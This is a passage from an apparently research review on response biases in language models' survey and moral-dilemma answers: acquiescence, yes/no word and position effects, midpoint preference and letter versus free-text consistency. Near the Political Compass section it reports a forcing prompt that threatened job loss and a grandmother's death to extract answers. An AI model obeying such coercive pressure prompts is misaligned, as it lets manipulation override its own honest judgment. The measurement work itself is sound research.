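The last column is higher than the first for every model, whereas a bias toward the word "no" should make it lower. In the "disagree" version, more than half of each model's answers were "yes". Braun found an increase in "no" because the analysis compared the number of "no" answers with the number of rejections in the neutral version. When the question asks about disagreement, however, "no" means acceptance. A tendency to reject the suggested answer fits the data better than a tendency to say "no". Either way, the English results show no human-like acquiescence.

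Results on other questions are more mixed. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about logical inference, such as whether someone who "must be at the party" is probably there. Each question had a correct answer, so they could measure bias as accuracy when "yes" was right minus accuracy when "no" was right. The score ranges from 1 for a model that always answers "yes" to −1 for one that always answers "no".

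Scores ran from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B. Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and 14 toward "no". Size did not determine the direction even within one family, as the Qwen3 models scored +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17 from smallest to largest. The models with the strongest biases often got the answers wrong, and larger models generally scored closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25.

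These are questions of logic, and Braun's were about legal texts, so neither study measures how readily a model agrees with an opinion. But they show that models don't all lean the same way, so a correction can't assume they do.

### Reverse-keyed personality items

Personality tests come closer to measuring opinions, and their reverse-keyed items have revealed acquiescence in language models since the early studies. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used a 50-item test of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, it subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed answers. This "agree bias" was close to zero in people on average, 0.6 in GPT-4, and 1.5 in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. It equals twice the bias in the formula above, so Llama 2 and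 GPT-3.5 answered about 0.75 points too high per item. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked about each item separately, so a model could not see its earlier answers. The main result is that models that agreed more with statements describing a trait also agreed more with statements describing its opposite. The correlation across models was between +0.61 and +0.81, depending on the trait. Among people it was between −0.69 and −0.82, which makes sense because people who agree that they worry a lot tend to disagree that they keep their cool.

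The correlation between F and R shows how much of the variation comes from bias. In the measurement model, F is the trait plus the bias, and R is twice the midpoint, minus the trait, plus the bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Without noise, their correlation is therefore 2s − 1, where s is the share of the variance that comes from bias. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 gives a share of 84%. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

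Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. Meyer and colleagues found that the ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the share of any one model's answer that is bias. Developers train most assistants to be helpful and polite, so the models may differ little in the traits, and then even a modest bias can account for most of the remaining variation.

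Misreading reverse-keyed statements could also produce the same pattern. If a model overlooked the "not" in "I am not talkative", it would answer 4 to both statements when describing itself as talkative, and 2 to both when describing itself as quiet. Across many such models, F and R would have a strong positive correlation, even though every answer followed from the content as the model read it. Under the formulas, this would count as bias, and every model would get a trait score of 3.

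*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of ordinary language models and of systems it calls decision models, such as Microsoft-Decision-1. It found evidence that some decision models misread items. A general tendency to agree should raise answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. For several decision models, almost all of the shift away from people's answers came from the reverse-keyed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 answered most negated statements as if they were positive. On an acquiescence index that balances the two kinds of item, decision models ranged from 0.27 standard deviations below people to 3.54 above, while the median ordinary language model was 0.21 above.

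The bias is also small when a model plays a described person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and organizational change. The average model agreed more than people did, by 0.24 standard deviations. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite, and 29 of the 37 leaned toward agreement. In all 31 models they checked, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were negatively correlated, as they are in people. This is consistent with the findings of Meyer and colleagues, who compared models without assigned characters, because here the profiles gave each model a different character each time.

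### The middle and the ends

The larger difference between models and people in the Lithuanian study was in how they used the scale. On average, the models chose the ends 22 percentage points less often than the employees and the midpoint 17 points more often. A model's answers for one person had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. Neither an instruction to avoid the bias nor examples of real employees' answers closed the gap. *Probable but Not Valid* reports a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 mini chose an extreme answer 2.4% of the time, compared with 27% for people, and every model chose the midpoint at least as often as people did.

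Models may favor the middle of a rating scale partly for reasons that have little to do with opinions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to pick a number. When the range was 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 in 30 of 33 conditions with instruction-tuned models and in 13 of 16 with base models. The models also avoided the ends of the range. They had no statement to agree or disagree with, so they must have favored 3 because of the number itself or its place in the range. A model with no clear view on a survey item may fall back on the same number, though the experiment did not test this.

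In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested the effect of a middle option by adding one to scales with an even number of options and removing it from scales with an odd number. This was one of ten kinds of change they made to 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Others included spelling errors, paraphrases, reversed answer options and a missing "don't know". Nine models answered the original and changed versions 25 times each, for 167,400 answers in total.

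Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models they tested moved toward the center when a four-point scale became a five-point scale. On other scale lengths, larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro still moved toward the center, but smaller ones were inconsistent. On an 11-point scale, every model except the smallest chose the middle significantly more often than any other option. The study compared these choices with an even spread over the options, but an unbiased model could also choose the middle often if its views were moderate. Comparing the four-point and five-point scales gives better evidence of a format effect because the question stays the same.

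The researchers expected the models to favor the first option, but all nine favored the last one. Models chose an option more often when reversing the list moved it from first to last place. The increase ranged from 5% in one model to more than 20-fold in Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, most of the choice experiments in the previous section found that models favored the first option. So a scale that always runs from "very important" to "not at all important" can shift answers in either direction, depending on the model and the questions.

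A middle option can also change what an answer means. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on people in which a middle category made answers more valid on topics where many respondents were truly neutral, and less valid on polarizing topics. People may choose the middle because they are torn, indifferent or unwilling to say. The study therefore left the middle option out of its political test, but let the models decline to answer.

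### The length and numbering of the scale

Rupprecht and colleagues found that longer scales made answers less stable. After a change in wording or layout, most models kept exactly the same distribution of answers on fewer questions when the scale had ten points than when it had four. Some of this is expected, because 25 answers can differ in more ways when there are more options. Rupprecht and colleagues recommend shorter scales for reproducible results.

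The Lithuanian study used both five-point and seven-point scales, and the models matched people worst on the seven-point scale. But only one questionnaire, on engagement at work, had seven points, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the questionnaire.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales, varying only the scale. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed only whole numbers or any number in the range, and either centered on zero (such as −2 to +2) or had no negative numbers (such as 1 to 5). They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature.

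Changing one feature moved the score by about 0.10 on average, which is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Jo and colleagues also divided the range into three equal categories, and the change moved about 20% of the texts into a different one. Rounding can explain some of this. A model that would score a text 0.30 can do so on an 11-point scale, but on a three-point scale with whole numbers it has to choose 0 or 0.5.

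Rounding cannot explain the effect of negative numbers, which was especially large for toxicity. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, unlike political leaning, which has two opposite poles. On a scale from −2 to +2, a model could reasonably put a harmless comment at −2, the lowest number, or at 0, the number that usually means "none". After conversion, these are 0 and 0.5. Jo and colleagues cite a survey that found a similar effect in people, who chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

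A detailed scoring guide did not make the models more consistent, though more reasoning helped the open models. The models here were rating texts, which gave them something to go by that a model rating its own personality does not have.

### Personality, political and cultural scores

Response bias can make a personality score look reliable. Psychologists often check a test with Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as answers to different items become more correlated. If some models agree with everything and others disagree with everything, answers to forward-keyed items will correlate across models whatever trait the items describe. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, including risk questionnaires and choices between lotteries. An instrument's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the number of items on which the trait and the bias pushed answers in opposite directions.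 They also found that the choice of items could change a model's profile. A model that answers 4 to everything looks extraverted if scored only on forward-keyed items and introverted if scored only on reverse-keyed ones.

The lottery tasks need the same counterbalancing as the experiments on position and labels, with "B" as the risky option in some questions and the safe option in others.

Narrow use of the scale can also raise alpha. In the Lithuanian study, alpha was higher for the models than for people in 79% of the comparisons. Even a normal alpha doesn't guarantee that a score predicts behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five test while they played characters described to them, and average alpha was between 0.79 and 0.86, similar to people's. But the scores correlated at only about 0.06 to 0.07 with the behavior they should have predicted.

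Some clinical tests have built-in checks for careless answers. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a long psychiatric questionnaire with a scale that counts inconsistent answers to related items. Models that scored above the usual human cutoff on this scale produced untrustworthy profiles. However, a model can pass this check and still favor the middle of a rating scale.

In political tests, agreement can look like a change of opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models statements that favored one side or the other of a political issue, with responses rated on a five-point scale. They reversed the scores for one side so that equal scores meant equal positions. A model that answers 4 to statements from both sides therefore scores 4 on one and 2 on the other, a two-point gap from agreement alone. The average gap was 1.14 points across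 the multiple-choice and written answers. Acquiescence on the rating scale cannot explain the whole gap, because the effect was also strong in the written answers. They interpret the multiple-choice gap as a difference in agreement, not purely as a change in policy views.

A test score can also become more moderate without any change in the direction of the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models a four-option political test with no middle answer, and measured the direction of the answers separately from their strength. When told to be centrist, one model chose the milder options more often, which would move its total score toward the center, but it mostly kept to the same side of each issue. In the standard condition, larger models favored the same political side more consistently from item to item, which is harder to explain by a preference for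 strong or mild answers.

Comparisons of cultural values face a similar problem. They often measure how close a model's answers are to those of different groups of people. Suppose a model always chooses the middle of the scale, which is 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. Its answers will always be 0.25 away from those of someone who answers 0.25 or 0.75 to every question, and 0.5 away from those of someone who answers 0 or 1. The model will seem to share the values of groups that give moderate answers, although it has expressed no values.

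*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) ran this test with answers from across Europe. The always-middle model appeared to align better with some social groups than with others, which can only come from the groups' different use of the scale. Among the real models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large matched people less well the more extreme their answers were, which suggests that both models favored middle answers. A closer match between either model and a social group is therefore weak evidence of shared values unless it exceeds the always-middle model's match with that group.

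## In a yes-no answer, is the model responding to the verdict, the word or its place on the page?

The answer differs by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "no" to almost everything, mostly because of the word itself and partly because "no" normally comes last. GPT-5.6-Luna looks balanced on plain yes-no questions. It leans toward affirming when letters stand for "yes" and "no", but less so when the question is phrased differently.

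### Reversing the question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered questions about 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did.

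That result is ambiguous, because doing nothing is often also the "no" answer. In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that the same course of action was "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call rather than help, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

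The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o was an exception to the tendency to say "no" in the second study.

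The models also favored inaction in its own right. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps others.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that the biases come from chat training, though the study compared versions of only one family of models.

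Reversing a question shows that the wording matters, but not which part of it. Huang designed an experiment to separate the verdict, the word and its position, which occur together in an ordinary "yes".

### Adding the order of the answers

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas taken from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, cost-benefit reasoning favors one course of action and a moral rule favors the other. Most of the models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate requests.

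Cheung and colleagues mostly replaced the whole question when they reversed it. Huang changed a single word, asking "Do you approve?" in one version and "Do you oppose?" in the other. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favor the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it (the "approve" version), and p₋ the share that favor it when "no" does (the "oppose" version). The formulas for the stance z and the bias b are the same as in the first section:

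z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 10% of the time and "yes" to "oppose" 20% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.10, p₋ is 0.80, z is −0.10 and b is −0.70. A simpler way to get b is to add the two "yes" rates and subtract 1, so a consistent respondent who approves 30% of the time and opposes 70% has a b of zero.

Huang also asked each version with the answers in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A pull toward the word "no" has the same effect in both orders, while a pull toward the last option favors "no" in the first order and "yes" in the second. So

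b (yes first) = word effect + position effect,

b (no first) = word effect − position effect.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, b was −0.91 with "yes" first, so its two "yes" rates added up to only 0.09. The word effect accounted for −0.70 of this, and the position effect, a pull toward the last option, accounted for −0.21. These figures imply a b of about −0.48 with "no" first. Reversing the printed order would therefore have nearly halved the measured bias, while averaging the two orders would still have left a bias of −0.70.

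The table shows this breakdown for eight models with reasoning off. The last column comes from the experiment with letters described below.

| Model | b, "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Pull toward affirming (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
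| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less precise than they look, because its replies were often not in the required form, which left only 43% of the planned sets of matching answers. The missing answers were also unevenly spread. When the question said "oppose" and "no" came first, only 56% of replies were usable, compared with 98% when "yes" came first.

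The evidence is also weaker than the number of requests suggests. Two dilemmas about a vet drew many refusals, so Huang left them out of the main analysis and based each interval on at most 18 dilemmas. Those 18 come from 12 stories, five of which appear in more than one version, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Huang also did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Even so, 139 of 276 effects had an interval that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. When effects had to survive such an adjustment and reach a minimum size, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias.

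### Is "no" to both questions a contradiction?

Someone who is neutral about an action could honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. If models are often neutral, a negative b partly measures neutrality.

Huang gives three reasons to doubt this. When the models could answer in their own words, nearly all their answers committed to one course. The pull toward "no" collapsed when other labels replaced "yes" and "no" in the same questions, but neutrality should not depend on labels. And two configurations, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, were close to undecided on nearly every dilemma, yet their word effects were −0.70 and +0.01.

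The second and third reasons are persuasive about Sonnet 4.5. The first is weaker because the open question required the models to decide, and a person without an opinion would also name a course of action if required to.

Huang also repeated the whole experiment on three configurations, using questions closer to those of Cheung and colleagues. One question asked about the cost-benefit course and the other about the alternative, so a respondent who must take one of them cannot consistently refuse both. With "yes" first, b went from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. Neutrality between "approve" and "oppose" therefore cannot account for the bias in these two models.

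### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

In a plain yes-no question, the word "yes" always affirms. Changing the printed order of the options cannot separate a preference for the word from a tendency to affirm, so the word effect in the table includes any acquiescence, meaning a tendency to affirm what the question proposes regardless of which word does so or where it is printed.

To isolate that tendency, Huang told the models to answer with a letter. "A" meant yes and "B" meant no in half the prompts, and the other half swapped the letters. Each question also used two verbs, "approve" and "oppose", and two printed orders, which makes eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter, because "A" means yes in half of them. It cancels a preference for the first option in the same way. It also cancels the model's stance, because affirming "approve" and affirming "oppose"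 are opposite positions. The pull toward affirming remains, and Huang calls it verdict attachment.

For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, with an interval that included zero. So the model's habit of answering "no" to plain questions is mostly a response to the word. Sonnet 4.5 was still biased when the answers were letters, leaning toward "B" by 0.40, though that estimate rests on 11 dilemmas. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) likewise found that earlier results on models' moral judgments depended on how the options were presented, and that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed the answers.

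GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. On plain yes-no questions its b was −0.08, close to balanced, but with letters as labels its pull toward affirming was +0.42. Combined with its stance of −0.28 in the same experiment, this means Luna affirmed "approve" about 57% of the time and "oppose" about 85% of the time. Luna's pull was between +0.16 and +0.42 with letters, numbers, signs and two sets of words as labels, each at three reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 5's pull was about +0.25 with letters and numbers but −0.10 with plus and minus signs, so it depends partly on the labels.

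Huang concludes that a balanced b can hide a strong pull toward the affirmative verdict. For that to be true of Luna, something in the plain yes-no question must cancel the pull, most obviously an equally strong pull toward the word "no". There is no sign of one in the label experiments. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, Luna's pull toward affirming was +0.36 and its pull toward either word was only +0.02. It is at least as likely that having to translate a verdict into a code produces the lean, and that it is absent from the plain question.

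The repeat with recast questions also weakens the result. When Huang asked Luna about each course of action in turn, the pull toward affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and neither lower figure is distinguishable from zero. Luna's word effect on plain yes-no questions, however, went from −0.03 to −0.29. The revised paper accordingly limits its headline figure to the one-word change from "approve" to "oppose". The size of a yes-no bias, and in Luna's case even its kind, thus depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

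### A stance measured without yes or no

To see where these biases matter most, Huang estimated each model's stance separately from its yes-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, and the difference between the ratings gave a stance, θ, from −1 (entirely for the rule) to +1 (entirely for the cost-benefit course).

Format also affects ratings, so Huang asked for them in 12 forms, combining two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and two directions (the high number meaning either more or less acceptable). After subtracting random variation between repeated answers, the standard deviation across forms was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration. Ratings differed much more between dilemmas, covering 1.35 of the 2 points available even in the configuration with the narrowest range.

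Repeating the questions would have helped little, because in the typical configuration 90% of the variation across forms came from the form and 10% from chance. The three wordings contributed most, and the choice between a 0 to 10 scale and a 0 to 100 scale contributed almost nothing. Scales with negative numbers moved the average by at most 0.06, far less than they did in the toxicity ratings that Jo and colleagues collected.

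The models largely agreed on which dilemmas favored the cost-benefit course, except for Gemini 3 Flash. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, it scored +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. Its written reasons and free-form answers matched its ratings, so it seems to have taken a different stance rather than misread the scale.

### Why the bias appears near a tie

Huang then fitted a logistic curve to each configuration's yes-no answers:

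p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The offset m is the strength of the bias, measured in the same units as the stance. The scale s says how sharply the answers respond to the stance, and a model with a small s gives nearly the same verdict every time unless its stance is close to zero.

For the word effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off, the fit gives an m of −0.416 and an s of 0.375. The table shows what these values imply for three stances, and what the same offset would imply in a model with an s of 0.1.

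| Stance θ | s = 0.375: p₊ and p₋ | b | s = 0.1: p₊ and p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 25% and 75% | −0.50 | 2% and 98% | −0.97 |
| 0.5 | 56% and 92% | −0.36 | 70% and 100% | −0.30 |
| 1 | 83% and 98% | −0.15 | nearly 100% in both | 0.00 |

At a tie, the offset alone decides the answer. Far from a tie, the bias becomes hard to detect although m has not changed, as in Buchanan and Foster's easy portfolio choices. With the same offset, a more decisive model has a larger bias near a tie and a smaller one far from it.

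A small average b can therefore mean several things. For GPT-5.4 mini, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie, where a bias would have been obvious, and the fitted offset for the word effect was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Huang calls this model robust, which is true for the word and the position, but the model also had a pull of +0.22 toward affirming when it answered with letters. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near a tie, and its fit implies two large offsets in opposite directions, one toward the word "no" and one toward the first option. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had an s of 0.03, so its answers were so decisive that the offset can hardly be estimated from the data.

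Many of the fits carry warnings, and in the worst cases, including the word effect in Sonnet 4.5, Huang trusts only the direction of the offset. The units also differ between models. If a model avoids the ends of a rating scale, its stances shrink, and m and s shrink in the same proportion. The ratio m/s is unaffected, so it is safer to compare. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering, for instance, m fell by 59%, but m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21, so the word bias had not improved relative to the model's decisiveness.

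Huang tested the approach on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI, and recorded the predictions before looking at any yes-no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49, while the predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 with the observed biases. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have come closer than the fitted curve. The test supports the curve as a description of averages in one model, but it is weak evidence that the curve can correct a single answer.

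### What reasoning changes

The largest biases on plain yes-no questions shrank when models actually reasoned before answering. With "yes" first, b went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

Other models did not follow this pattern. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but barely changed the word effect. In GPT-5.4 mini, b rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high setting. Luna's b stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings, but its pull toward affirming with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, so reasoning affected Luna in a way that b alone does not show.

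A reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5% of questions and Sonnet 5 on 99.1%, so "low reasoning" and "no reasoning" are nearly identical conditions for these models. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven.

The Sonnet 4.6 comparison is harder to interpret because Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the others. Over seven weeks, with the same model name and reasoning off, one measure of that model's order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while b with "yes" first stayed at −0.27. Huang could not tell what had changed at the provider. A bias estimate for a commercial model may go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

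### Decisions in the model's own words

If the code for the reply causes the bias, a researcher can remove the code. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to say what they would do in each dilemma in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. Two other models, from different families, then read each answer and recorded which course the configuration chose, or that it did not commit to one.

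Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and they never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 cases where both recorded one. All 159 disagreements were about whether the answer made a choice at all. Reordering or renaming the options shown to the readers did not reverse any recorded choice. The readers' judgments were therefore far more stable than the yes-no answers, although the readers are also language models, and one comes from the same company as several of the models it judged.

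The stances from these answers also correlate with the other two measures across dilemmas. The median correlation over the 21 configurations was 0.87 with the rating-based stance and also 0.87 with z, the yes-no stance averaged over the reversed forms. However, these correlations would not change if answering freely made a model 0.2 points more favorable to the cost-benefit course in every dilemma. The three measures therefore agree on which dilemmas make a model more favorable to that course, but they may differ on how favorable it is.

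The dilemmas were also familiar and may have appeared in the models' training data, and each had a fixed text. Models may commit to a choice less often on questions of policy or taste, where "it depends" is a natural reply, which would leave the readers with more answers of the kind they found hardest. Huang checked 120 difficult answers without seeing the readers' verdicts and disagreed with them about the direction of a choice only once. On whether an answer made a choice at all, Huang agreed with one reader 88% of the time and with the other 78%.

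## Does a model give the same opinion in free text as it does by letter?

A model often gives the same opinion in both formats, but not often enough for one answer to substitute for the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put matched political questions to seven open-weight models in both formats, and the two answers took the same side in 70.6% of cases. Two unrelated answers would agree about half the time, or more if the models lean the same way on most issues. Some older and smaller models were less consistent, and the letter with the highest probability often differed from the option the model then chose in writing.

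### The most probable letter and the written answer

*My Answer is C* measured how often a model's letter answer differs from its free-text answer, using 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with ten random option orders per question. The researchers compared the most probable letter, counting "Refused" as an option, with the option that a classifier assigned to the model's free-text reply. They trained the classifier on hand-labeled replies, and it was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for a plain search for matching text.

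The written answer and the first token disagreed on 66.2% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.3% of those from the 70-billion version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, because the small model declined to answer about half of the questions in writing, but many mismatches involved no refusal. Even on exam questions, the small model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens.

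Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six. Showing them an example of the reply format often made it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", "C" was the most probable first token in about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both kinds of answer moved toward "A" and "B". A sample answer in the prompt can therefore cause its own label effect.

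Written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. With the loosest instruction, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers over the ten orders was 1.19 by first token and 0.41 in writing, where 0 means the same answer every time. Refusals may explain part of this difference, since a model that refuses the same question in all ten orders is perfectly consistent. Mixtral, another of the six models, was more consistent by first token. In *Look at the Text*, the two methods were about equally robust for Mistral, the only model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

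### The Political Compass Test in 2024

The best-known comparison of letter answers with free text is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, January 2024), though its models are long out of date. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers are converted into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, both between −10 and 10.

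Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models added an instruction to make the model choose. Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and counted how often ten models still picked one of the four options. GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr never did, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 did so once in total. Llama 2 7B picked an option for 6.5% of the propositions, and an early Mistral 7B did so most often, for 75.8%.

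The researchers then read 100 of the replies without a valid choice. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were plain refusals. Most gave arguments for both sides, and 22 argued for one side. Those 22 replies give some indication of a stance, which a count of valid letters misses.

Next, the researchers tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. The strongest added that if it didn't, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the ones with threats, and the early Mistral model answered every time. Any political score for these models therefore described their behavior under a particular form of pressure, and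 the form that worked differed between models.

Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. The two results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the test's own placement for 2020.

To compare letter answers with free text, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar about each proposition, using ten versions of the request. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched the researchers' in at least 99% of the cases they checked. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed by letter but mostly disagreed in writing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern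 on any proposition. The writing requests still told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment compares two ways of forcing an answer.

Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes moved the models to the right economically and toward the libertarian end socially. Given the totals, their percentages correspond to 4 of 6 economic changes and 11 of 13 social changes for GPT-3.5, and 7 of 10 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. A general shift toward disagreement could explain much of this without any change in political views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked out the test's unpublished scoring weights by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Of the 43 propositions that count toward the social score, agreement moves the score in one direction on 31 and in the other on 12, so a model that disagreed more with everything would drift to one side.

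The economic propositions split evenly, nine and nine, so disagreement alone should not move the economic score much. But a handful of changes per model is too little evidence of a real move to the right.

### Does the left lean survive outside multiple choice?

Many studies, most of them using forced-choice tests, have found that instruction-tuned models lean left. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave one instruction-tuned model 84 open-ended sentence beginnings to complete, and it produced neutral text with several perspectives every time. The paper suggests that the left lean may come from the format, because a forced choice leaves no room for balance. That is possible, but balanced text doesn't show which side the model would choose if it had to, and a user who asks which of two policies is better wants a choice.

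*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that much of this research has poor methods, especially where it uses questionnaires, but argues that so many studies with the same result must have found something real. This argument is weakened by the studies' shared format, since a bias in the format would produce the same agreement. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) is better evidence because it took its questions from the World Values Survey, varied the prompts and used automatic stance detection on open-text answers. Two papers cite it for different but compatible conclusions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites it as showing that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias, while *On the Inevitability* cites it as showing that the lean remains after controls for the prompt.

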